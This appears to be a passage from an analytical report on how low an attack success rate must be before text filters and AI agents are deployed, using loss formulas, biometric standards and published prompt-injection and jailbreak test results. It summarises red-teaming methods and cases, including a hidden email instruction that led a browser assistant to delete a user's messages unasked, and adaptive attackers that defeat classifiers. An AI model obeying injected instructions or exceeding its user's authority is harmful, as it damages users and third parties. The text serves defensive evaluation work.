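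Added effort deters bulk spam best, because each message earns so little. A thief who wants one valuable document can accept twice the effort, or even the 40-fold increase that the UK institute measured. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, which is a small expense for a large fraud. An attacker who wants to cause harm and doesn't care about profit may be limited only by skill and money.

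AI can remove much of this protection even if the training still doubles the attacker's cost. If an AI agent did the contractors' work for a hundredth of the price, a success would cost 6.5 cents against the original classifier and 13 cents against the trained one. The training would then deter only attackers who expected to make between 6.5 and 13 cents from a success. Agents could also save time by working in parallel. About 40 of them could, in principle, do seven hours of searching in 10 minutes, if the work divides evenly and the operator gives them all access.

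Defenders can also use automation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training in which an AI agent writes the attacks. In tests of prompt injections hidden in outside content, the share the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need an average of 476 attempts per success instead of about 27. That is an 18-fold increase, much more than Redwood achieved. The test used the same family of automated attacker as the training, so an attacker the model wasn't trained against might need fewer attempts. If each attempt costs one cent, 476 attempts still cost less than $5.

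Even when a defense adds too little effort to deter anyone, it can still slow attackers down. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts gives the operator hundreds of chances to notice, provided the attacker is working on the real system and not a private copy. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong protections on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

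*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that an attacker who fails against one chatbot will probably try others, so the weakest capable model largely determines how safe the public is. A company that runs a spam filter may be content to drive spammers to its competitors, but it can't divert a fraudster who is after its own customers.

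## Working out the rate a deployment can bear

Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends on how much harm the successes do. An operator can estimate that harm over a fixed period, such as a month:

**Expected loss = attack attempts × residual rate × chance that other controls fail × harm per success**

The residual rate is the attack success rate that remains with the defense in place. If the operator can say how large a loss is acceptable, the same formula gives a limit on the rate:

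**Largest tolerable rate = tolerable loss / (attack attempts × chance that other controls fail × harm per success)**

### Three filters with the same rate

This table gives the limit for a spam filter, a bank's filter for accidental financial advice, and a filter that looks for prompt injection in the mail read by an assistant that can also send email. The figures are invented, except for the 33.7 percent rate, which comes from MIT's news classifier and is assumed to apply to all three filters.

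| Per month | Spam filter | Bank's advice filter | Email assistant's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance that other controls fail | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $0.02 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss if every attempt beat the filter | $3,000 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tolerable loss | $1,500 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| **Largest tolerable rate** | **50%** | **5%** | **0.5%** |
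| Expected loss at 33.7% | $1,011 | $6,740 | $337,000 |

The spam filter passes, but only because the defense halved its attack success rate. At 66 percent, its expected loss would be $1,980, which is too high. The email assistant's filter has a rate 67 times too high, and halving it again would still leave it far too high. To show that this filter's rate was below 0.5 percent, a tester would need to run about 600 attacks without a single success.

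The bank needs a different rate, the share of ordinary, unaltered advice that its filter misses, because most of the "attempts" are accidents. If that share is 4 percent, the expected loss is $800, which is within the limit. But if customers deliberately steer the chatbot in 10 of the 200 cases, the filter would miss about 36 percent of those (the 4 percent it misses anyway, plus 33.7 percent of the rest), and the expected loss would rise to about $1,120, just over the limit.

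It also matters what happens if the operator doesn't deploy. Spam arrives whether or not there is a filter, so a filter that fails the test may still be much better than none. The email assistant creates a new risk. If its filter isn't good enough, the operator can avoid the whole loss by not letting the assistant send email.

### Where the numbers come from

The operator's logs record only the attacks the filter caught. If the filter catches 200,000 disguised messages a month and misses 33.7 percent, the total is about 200,000 / 0.663, or 302,000. The success rate must also be for the attack people will actually use. CLARE succeeded against MIT's defended news classifier 81.4 percent of the time, and if spammers had an equally effective attack, the spam filter's expected loss would be $2,442.

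The chance that other controls fail should be measured on attacks that have already fooled the filter. Two filters that each miss 33.7 percent of attacks would together miss about 11 percent if their errors were independent, but as much as 33.7 percent if the same messages fool both. Some controls can also help the attacker. In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), said that lists of approved commands have made some injections easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

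The harm per successful attack is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it grows as the system is allowed to do more. Fogel points out that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

Any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With 450,000 spam messages a month instead of 300,000, the largest tolerable rate would fall to 33.3 percent and the spam filter would narrowly fail. The email assistant's filter would fail even if its expected loss were a tenth of the estimate. I would trust the formula when the result is that clear, and treat a narrow pass as a reason to collect better numbers.

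Attackers may also respond to the defense by making more attempts. A spammer who wants 1,000 messages delivered can send twice as many when the rate halves, leaving the operator's loss unchanged. The formula gives the right reduction only if the number of attempts stays the same.

### When the average misleads

#### A single disaster

The $50,000 in the table is an average. Every leak might cost about $50,000, or 99 leaks in 100 might cost $100 each and the other $5 million. The expected loss is nearly the same in both cases, but a small company might survive the steady losses and not the single large one.

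In that case it makes more sense to limit the chance of a disaster. When the chance is small, the limit is approximately:

**Largest tolerable rate ≈ acceptable chance of a disaster / (attack attempts × chance that other controls fail × share of successes that are disasters)**

The assistant faces 1,200 attempts a year, other controls fail 20 percent of the time, and one success in 100 is a disaster. At the "tolerable" attack success rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of a disaster is about 1.2 percent a year. If the company will accept only a 0.1 percent chance a year, the largest tolerable success rate falls to about 0.04 percent, and a tester would have to run about 7,200 attacks without a success to establish it.

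If every successful attack caused a disaster, the limit would be about 0.0004 percent, and the test would need 720,000 attacks. An operator in this position can't rely on a measured rate and has to make sure that fooling the filter isn't enough to cause a disaster.

#### One success copied to many targets

The formula treats each attempt as a new try with the same chance of success. But an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to everyone who uses the same filter.

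Suppose 1,000 companies use the email assistant, and an attacker sends the same message to each. At a residual rate of 0.5 percent, with other controls failing 20 percent of the time, the formula gives an expected one leak. If the attacker has already tested the message on their own copy of the assistant, it will probably get past all 1,000 filters, which raises the expected number of leaks to 200. At $50,000 each, those leaks would cost $10 million.

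When attackers copy a working message to many targets, the operator should count the search for that message as one attempt and multiply the harm by the number of targets the message can reach before someone blocks it.

#### A lower rate that invites more risk

An operator who sees the attack success rate fall may relax another safeguard. Suppose an assistant asks its user to approve each email, and users catch 80 percent of the malicious ones. With a filter that misses 66 percent of attacks, 13 percent succeed. The operator installs a better filter, which misses 33.7 percent, and then drops the approval step because it annoys people. Now 33.7 percent of attacks succeed, two and a half times as many as before.

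The same thing happens if the operator gives the assistant access to more valuable files, which raises the harm from each successful attack. The calculation has to be based on the system as people will use it after the improvement.

### Fixing the false positive rate

A filter that flags every message has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless message. A stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate but flags more harmless messages, so an attack success rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

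Suppose retraining cuts a filter's attack success rate from 66 to 33.7 percent, but raises the share of harmless messages it flags from 0.1 to 1 percent. To compare the two versions fairly, an evaluator would make the original filter stricter until it also flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, then attack it again. If its attack success rate were then 35 percent, changing the threshold would have worked almost as well as retraining.

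The tester should choose a false positive rate that the operator can tolerate, set each filter's threshold to produce that rate on unaltered harmless messages, and keep the thresholds fixed during the attacks.

Face-recognition testers already fix one error rate and measure the other. According to the face-recognition company Paravision, NIST does this when it tests software that detects photos, masks and other fakes. One set of results fixes the share of real faces wrongly rejected at 1 percent and gives the share of fakes accepted. Another fixes the share of fakes accepted at 1 percent and gives the share of real faces rejected.

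To choose the threshold, the operator can add the cost of false positives to the expected loss:

**Total cost = expected loss from attacks + harmless messages × false positive rate × cost per false positive**

Suppose a stricter threshold would lower the attack success rate from 33.7 to 20 percent and raise the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. With a million harmless messages a day, that is 30,000 more false positives a month. For the spam filter in the table, the change would save $411 a month, so it would be worthwhile only if losing a real email costs less than 1.4 cents, and it almost certainly costs more. If the email assistant handled the same volume of mail, the change would save $137,000 a month and be worthwhile if each false positive cost less than $4.57.

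### When almost every message is harmless

Even a low false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of alarms. This table assumes a million harmless messages and 100 attacks a day, a filter that catches 66.3 percent of the attacks, and a person who takes one minute to check each flagged message.

| False positive rate | Harmless messages flagged per day | Time to check them | Share of flagged messages that are attacks |
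|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 167 hours | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17 hours | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.7 hours | 40% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 minutes | 87% |

At 0.1 percent, two people would spend the whole working day on false alarms, and an operator who banned every flagged sender would ban about 15 innocent people for each attacker.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the filter is. This is called the base-rate problem. In a test where about one message in eight was spam, Hummel and colleagues' spam filter flagged 68 messages, and 66 of them, or 97 percent, were spam. If the filter had the same error rates on a stream where only one message in 10,000 was spam, about 2 percent of the messages it flagged would be spam.

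Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the problem for software that detects network break-ins. In his example, a small office's computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each, so 20 records in a million, or one in 50,000, belong to an intrusion.

By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is:

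**Share of alarms that are real = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)**

Here b is the base rate, D is the share of intrusions detected, and F is the false positive rate. If b is one in 50,000, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions at that false positive rate, 58 percent of its alarms are real. If it catches every intrusion but has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

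Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of an intrusion detector more than missed intrusions do. The table of messages has the same pattern. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, cutting the attack success rate from 66 to 33.7 percent raises the share of alarms that are real only from 3 to 6 percent. Then cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent raises that share to 40 percent.

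False alarms also make people less careful. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites research on power stations, factories and ships. That research suggests that most operators will have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

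The base-rate problem is mild for ordinary spam, which is common, but severe for prompt injection if only a few messages in a million contain an attack. A detector that does well on a test set of half attacks and half harmless messages may be useless in an inbox where attacks are that rare.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless text, though harmless messages are easier to collect than good attacks. The 0.4 percent rate in Hummel and colleagues' test, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.5 percent. At a million messages a day, the classifier could produce anywhere from about 1,100 to 15,000 false positives. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless messages with none flagged.

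### Numerical limits for fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint and face recognition systems can be fooled, as text filters can. Someone may try to unlock a phone with a molded copy of its owner's fingerprint or a photo of their face. The share of such attempts that succeed is called the spoof acceptance rate, and it is a form of attack success rate. There are published limits for this rate, but none for text filters.

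Google's compatibility requirements for makers of Android phones set limits on spoof acceptance rate that divide biometric sensors into three classes. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits for an industry program that certifies login technology and face checks for remote identity verification. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets limits for US government services.

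| System | Highest spoof acceptance rate | Limit on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Android, Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | PIN or password after at most 20 |
| Android, Class 2 | 20% | PIN, password or Class 3 sensor after 3 |
| Android, Class 1 | 30% | PIN, password or Class 3 sensor after 3 |
| FIDO Alliance, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each kind of spoof | Set in separate FIDO security rules |
| FIDO Alliance, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each kind of spoof | Set in separate FIDO security rules |
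| FIDO Alliance, remote face verification | 7% for each kind of spoof, and under 4% overall | 5 attempts in all |
| NIST, with spoof detection | Under 7% (recommended, not required) | Delays after 10, shut-off after 100 |

The Android figures are overall rates. For Class 3, the requirements also allow a rate of up to 20 percent for a group of more elaborate spoofs. NIST requires spoof detection for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints. A system without spoof detection must impose delays after 5 failures and shut off after 50.

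#### Why the number of attempts matters

As with text filters, a low rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying, so neither limit means much without the other. If attempts are independent and every failed spoof counts toward the limit, a Class 2 sensor at 20 percent with 3 attempts gives the attacker a 49 percent chance. A Class 3 sensor at 7 percent with 20 attempts gives a 77 percent chance, although it is supposed to be the stronger one. (The real chances are probably lower, because a bad copy of a fingerprint may fail every time.)

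NIST also allows biometrics only in combination with something the person has, such as a phone or security key, because a fingerprint or face match is probabilistic and the usual error rate for strangers doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. Fingerprints and faces aren't secret either, since people leave prints on objects and photos online. In the expected-loss formula, this requirement lowers the chance that other controls fail.

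#### Where 7 percent came from

Google chose the 7 percent limit because most fingerprint sensors already had a rate of about 7 percent (Mohan, 2018, *Better Biometrics in Android P*). Nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of harm. Google expected it might lower the limit as the technology improved, but the limit for the strongest class is still 7 percent.

Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* (2023) reports industry criticism that the limit for "strong" security is too lax and should be closer to 1 percent. When an earlier draft of NIST's guidelines recommended a rate of less than 15 percent, FaceTec, which sells face-verification software, urged NIST to require zero. The final version recommends less than 7 percent. In practice, a standard could at most require that no spoof succeed in a test of a given size.

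Google considered harm when deciding what each class of sensor may do. When it introduced the 7 percent limit, sensors above it could unlock a phone but couldn't authorize payments. Android still allows only Class 3 sensors to release the cryptographic keys that apps use to protect sensitive actions. A weaker sensor is acceptable where a successful attack does less damage. For the same reason, a spam filter can have a higher attack success rate than an email assistant's filter.

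#### How testers apply the limits

Biometric tests avoid some of the mistakes common in tests of text classifiers. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* tells testers to first look for the device's weakest point. For a face sensor, they try different photos, masks, lighting and angles, then measure the success rate using the version that unlocks the phone most reliably. The FIDO Alliance requires the manufacturer to fix the threshold before the test, so nobody can use a strict setting against spoofs and a lenient one for real users.

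The FIDO Alliance also applies its limit separately to each of 14 kinds of spoof. A sensor that blocked 13 kinds completely but accepted the last one half the time would fail, even though its average acceptance rate would be under 4 percent if testers tried each kind equally often.

The measured rates remain uncertain. Android recommends a test large enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a sensor measured at 7 percent could have a true rate of 2 to 12 percent. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit, because otherwise they might fail the test by chance.

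### No equivalent for text classifiers

No standard appears to set a maximum attack success rate for text classifiers. The NIST report on attacks against machine learning classifies the attacks and defines terms, but doesn't set a limit. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to a set of rules. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. Those requirements concern how organizations design, test and maintain their systems, and don't seem to include a numerical limit on successful attacks. OWASP's guidance on prompt injection doesn't appear to set one either.

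A single acceptable attack success rate for all text classifiers would be hard to justify, because the consequences of failure vary widely between the jobs they do, whereas a fingerprint sensor does roughly the same job on every phone. Someone attacking a text classifier can also often work from anywhere and reuse a successful message on thousands of targets, while someone attacking a fingerprint sensor usually needs the phone in hand and a copy of one person's finger. NIST recommends in its biometric guidelines that fingerprints and faces be compared on the user's own device for a similar reason, since a central system gives attackers more scope for large-scale attacks.

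The 7 percent limit for biometrics therefore isn't a sensible default for text. In the invented examples, it would be needlessly strict for the spam filter and 14 times too lenient for the email assistant's filter.

An operator can still copy the way biometric standards use their limits. The company with the email assistant could have it only draft replies for a person to send until the filter's attack success rate is below 0.5 percent for every kind of attack in the test, at a fixed false positive rate and with a cap on attempts. After that, the company could let the assistant send email by itself.

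## Systems released with a known attack success rate

There is no standard for an acceptable attack success rate, so developers decide for themselves what rate is low enough for a release. Anthropic has published figures for its browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, covering several of these release decisions. The assistant reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms using its user's logins, so anyone who can put text on a page or in an email can try to give it instructions. Its safeguards include classifiers that scan what it reads, but the published rates are for the whole system.

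### A limited release at 11.2 percent

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports the test that preceded the first release, in August 2025. The test covered 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that appeared to be from the user's employer contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and the assistant deleted them without asking. Attacks succeeded in 23.6 percent of cases before Anthropic added mitigations and 11.2 percent afterwards. The mitigations included better standing instructions on sensitive data, a ban on visiting financial, adult and piracy sites, and early versions of the classifiers.

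Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers at first. It asked for volunteers whose setups weren't safety-critical, advised them to keep the assistant away from financial, legal and medical sites, and wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release. By default, the assistant also asked permission before buying or publishing anything or sharing personal data. Testers measured the 11.2 percent attack success rate in an autonomous mode that skips most of these requests, so the figure doesn't account for the protection they gave pilot users.

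Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such an assistant could be a good idea without protection that works every time, or that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk. But he credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach he had seen. The next day he quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier on AI agents in general: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

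Anthropic justified the release by arguing that other companies' browser agents were already appearing, that its own older tool for operating a computer had a higher attack success rate, and that real use would expose attacks that internal tests miss. Those are decent reasons for the small trial with informed volunteers that Anthropic ran, but they don't answer Willison's objection to the product itself.

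Much of the disagreement is about how often users would refuse malicious actions. The 11.2 percent attack success rate would fall to about 1 percent if users refused nine in ten of the malicious actions put to them, but would stay the same if they approved whatever the assistant proposed. Neither Anthropic nor Willison gave a figure for the refusal rate, which is needed to calculate losses.

### A stronger test and a wider release

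By November 2025 Anthropic had a tougher test. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work, adapted them as it went, and got 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
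| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic wrote that a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", but it opened the assistant to everyone on its Max plan, and in December to its other paid plans, citing months of real-world testing.

In August, the first safeguards had appeared to stop more than half of the attacks that succeeded without them. Against the new attacker, they stopped 22 percent of such attacks for Sonnet 4 and only 5 percent for Opus 4.5 (middle column).

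The two tests aren't strictly comparable, so 11.2 and 1.4 percent shouldn't be read as an eightfold fall in the rate. The August test used a set of 123 cases, while the November attacker revised its attempts. The August rate is a share of test cases, and the November rate is a share of the attacks the model encountered. The starting points may differ too, because Anthropic's August chart labels 23.6 percent as the rate with earlier mitigations in place, while the November test began with the model alone. It is probably a coincidence that 11.2 and 10.7 percent are so close.

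Comparisons within the November table are more reliable. For Sonnet 4, the newer safeguards cut the attack success rate from 10.7 to 2 percent. But these rates are per attempt, and Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts worked. That share could be far higher than the per-attempt rate of 1.4 percent.

### The November safeguards meet new attacks

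The same thing then happened to the safeguards that replaced the August ones. In 2026, Anthropic found that no attack in its original test succeeded against its newest models, even with the safeguards off. It replaced that test with attacks from professional red-teamers, whose job is to break systems. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the results, including a rerun of Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025.

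| Safeguards | In the test published at the time | In a later test |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23.6% → 11.2% | 13.8% → 10.7% (Sonnet 4) |
| November 2025 | 8.0% → 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | 17.6% → 16.7% (Opus 4.5) |

In the first test, the November safeguards stopped 82 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in the second they stopped only 5 percent. This is probably because the November attacker relied on known techniques, which the classifiers had learned to recognize, while the professionals used attacks the classifiers hadn't been trained on.

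Anthropic set the model to reason before acting in the later test but not in the November one, and graded the two tests differently, so comparisons between the two columns are rough. The fall from 17.6 to 16.7 percent is unaffected because both figures come from the later test. An operator who used 1.4 percent in a loss calculation in November would have underestimated these attackers' success rate by a factor of about 12.

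### Zero in the system cards

The system cards for 2026 contain much lower rates for the browser test. The attacker gets ten attempts in each environment, and the models reason before acting:

| Published | Model | Environments | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July | Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July | Opus 5 | 129 | 3.7% | 0% |
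| September | Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |

The July and September figures are for "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It combines probes, which scan incoming content for hidden instructions, with a second classifier that checks each action before the assistant carries it out, so an attack has to get past both. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

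For Opus 4.8, nearly all the protection came from the safeguards. Attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments without them, and in one with auto mode. VentureBeat (2026) points out that companies building their own agents on Anthropic's API don't get the browser safeguards. Such a company should plan around an attack success rate of 31.5 percent, or run its own test, because the 0.5 percent rate is for Anthropic's own products.

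A rate of zero in 129 environments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent. A bigger reservation is that, according to Anthropic's September card, the red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and testers then applied them to the newer ones. The attacks still worked on the newer models without safeguards, but nobody was revising them against Fable 5.1 in auto mode, and a new search might find one that works.

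Anthropic's coding tests show how much a better attacker can change the result. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in a coding environment even when the attacker had 200 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of its Shade program on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic ran the old and new versions against Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios:

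| Opus 5, coding | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded, no probes | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Attempts that succeeded, with probes | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, with probes | 11 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a useful stress test that gives the attacker more help than a real attacker would have, since Gray Swan trained the program on the same scenarios used in the test. The test also used only the probes as safeguards, without auto mode's second classifier. Still, the success rate with probes rose from well under 1 percent to 18 percent because the attacker improved, not because the model or its probes had become worse.

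Other developers publish less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported one prompt injection figure, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. OpenAI still released the model. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance but gave no rate. Meta reported that a pair of protective programs cut the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 percent. One of the two programs belongs to the PromptGuard family of detectors, which Nasr and colleagues evaded more than 90 percent of the time with a determined search.

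### Fewer approvals, more users

As the measured rates fell, Anthropic relaxed some of the other controls. The assistant is now available on every paid plan. Its main version approves its own actions by default and pauses only when a classifier flags a risk, whereas autonomous operation was an experimental option in the 2025 pilot. The pilot also barred the assistant from financial sites, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now lists them as sites the assistant may visit after asking permission.

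This is the trade-off from the previous section, in which a better filter leads an operator to drop a human check. Anthropic avoided the worst version of that mistake by measuring the system with automatic approvals switched on, so the rates of 0 and 0.08 percent don't depend on users noticing attacks. Those rates will carry over to real use only if the classifiers hold up against attacks that aren't in the test, and users who are asked for fewer approvals have fewer chances to catch attacks that get through.

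The user bears most of the risk. Anthropic states on its safety page that users remain responsible for everything the assistant does on their behalf, including purchases and messages. It strongly advises against using the assistant to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to such accounts. People whose messages are in a user's inbox also bear some of the risk, without having agreed to it.

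A user can avoid the danger by doing the task by hand, though more slowly, so the assistant's benefit has to outweigh the whole expected loss from attacks. The advice to keep it away from banking and medical records reduces the harm from each successful attack, but it also rules out some of the tasks people most want help with. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, these restrictions may have to stay even when test results look perfect.

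### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers defend against a different attacker, a user who tries to jailbreak the chatbot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one classifier that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. Either can stop the exchange. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. They mainly aimed to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers.

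Invited testers attacked an early version of the classifiers for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a version that refused less and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The attack success rate was 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. On a sample of real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 percent more computing.

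In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version by getting it to answer eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4 percent attack success rate on prepared prompts was therefore a fair sign that the system was hard to beat, but persistent people could still beat it.

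A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper to run. A small, fast check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The system added about 1 percent to computing costs and refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

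A chemical attack would mainly harm the public, not the people using the chatbot. If the classifiers fail, the chatbot is still trained to refuse requests for help with such an attack, Anthropic can ban accounts, and an attacker still needs materials and skill. But if none of these stopped an attack, the harm could be enormous, so even a large cut in the attack success rate can't justify a release by itself.

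One alternative is to restrict who gets the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version released to the public, is the same underlying model with safeguards that pass requests on certain topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic made those safeguards strict, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

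A strict filter against dangerous users can make a system easier for outsiders to hijack. This happened in the September browser test, where a misuse classifier redirected about 16 percent of the attempts against Fable 5.1 to an older model. With auto mode off, those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful prompt injections, and 20 of the 21 were against Opus 4.8. Auto mode blocked all 29, but a tester who measured each filter separately would have missed the problem.

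### A better text encoder for Gmail

Google faced a much easier decision with RETVec, an encoder that turns text into numbers for a classifier. Many older encoders look up words, or pieces of words, in a fixed list, so a spammer who writes "netw0rk" gives the classifier unfamiliar input. RETVec works from the characters instead. Google trained it on misspelled words so that "netw0rk" and "network" produce nearly the same numbers, which removes much of the benefit of misspelling.

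In *Improving Text Classification Resilience and Efficiency with RETVec* (2023), Google reported that it had replaced the old encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec. The spam detection rate improved by 38 percent, the false positive rate fell by 19.4 percent, and the classifier used 83 percent less time on Google's AI chips.

These are relative changes, so we can't tell from them how much spam still gets through. If the detection rate is the share of spam caught, it was at most about 72 percent before the 38 percent rise, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Google has long said that Gmail as a whole blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, so the 38 percent probably describes one classifier among several, or only the spam that is hardest to catch. It also isn't an attack success rate, because it was measured on ordinary mail and not on messages found by searching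 for ways to fool the new encoder.

Google could still deploy RETVec without knowing that rate. Spam was arriving either way, and the old encoder caught less of it and flagged more real mail. Gmail's users bore the risk, but a missed advertisement takes a few seconds of each user's time, and they can report it or move a real email out of the spam folder. Gmail also checks senders and links, which may catch a message that gets past the text classifier.

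A stricter filter usually has to catch enough extra spam to justify its additional false positives, but here missed spam and false positives both fell. Even if spammers later found tricks that cancelled the whole gain in detection, Google could still have fewer false positives and a cheaper filter.

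## Small gains or a different kind of defense

Google's encoder didn't rule out any attack, but it improved Gmail's spam filter and was still worth deploying. Chandler reports that Kalyan Veeramachaneni, senior author on the MIT research, thinks even an improvement of 2 percent can be important, because people use text classifiers in billions of interactions, so a small percentage can affect millions of transactions.

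The opposing view is that attackers will work around small gains, so operators need defenses that still hold when the classifier gets something wrong.

### The argument from volume

Most interactions aren't attacks, so a lower attack success rate affects only a small share of them. Suppose a platform handles a billion posts and one in 1,000 is a disguised attack. Cutting the rate by 2 percentage points then stops about 20,000 attacks, rather than the 20 million it would stop if every post were an attack. The same cut would stop a million attacks only if there were 50 million of them.

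Accidental errors do occur across billions of posts, but their number depends on clean accuracy, which the defense slightly reduced in most settings. Anyone who multiplies the defense's gain by billions has to multiply this loss too. For distilBERT on hate speech, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points while after-attack accuracy rose by 23.7 points. On the same billion posts, that would mean about 13 million more errors on ordinary posts and 237,000 fewer on attacked ones. Total errors would fall only if attackers had disguised more than about one post in 20. A missed attack may do more harm than an ordinary error, so the totals alone don't determine whether the defense is worth deploying.

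The argument works better for untargeted abuse. Some spammers send a batch of disguised messages and never check which ones arrive. If they send 50 million, a 2-point cut in attack success rate keeps a million out of people's inboxes. The operator should measure the cut on disguises already in circulation, since these spammers don't search for new ones.

Much of the gain can disappear once attackers respond. A spammer whose success rate drops from 66 to 64 percent can deliver as many messages as before by sending only 3 percent more. A spammer who switches to a kind of edit that the retraining didn't cover may succeed as often as before.

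Small gains could still add up. Ten improvements that each stopped a tenth of the remaining attacks would bring a rate of 66 percent down to 23 percent. But each one would have to work against attacks that had beaten all the earlier ones, including attacks that people devised in response. An operator can't assume each one will, since Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards did well in one test and badly in a later one.

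### Two filters in a row

A quick way to combine gains is to put one filter behind another. Two filters that each miss 33.7 percent of attacks together miss about 11 percent, but only if their failures are independent. The general formula is:

**Share that beats both = share that beats the first × share of those that also beats the second**

The last term is often well above 33.7 percent, partly because some messages are hard for any filter to catch. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks are hard and 700 are easy, and each filter misses 270 of the hard ones and 67 of the easy ones, 337 in all. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, about 243 hard attacks and 6 easy ones get past both filters, or 25 percent of all attacks.

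Filters built in similar ways also share weaknesses. Three of the detection classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke were BERT-based models with similar training, so an attack unlike any in their training data could get past all three.

The attacker can also search against both filters at once. A program like TextFooler normally stops when it has fooled one classifier, but it can continue until a message passes both filters. The filters' separate miss rates are then a poor guide to how often the search will succeed.

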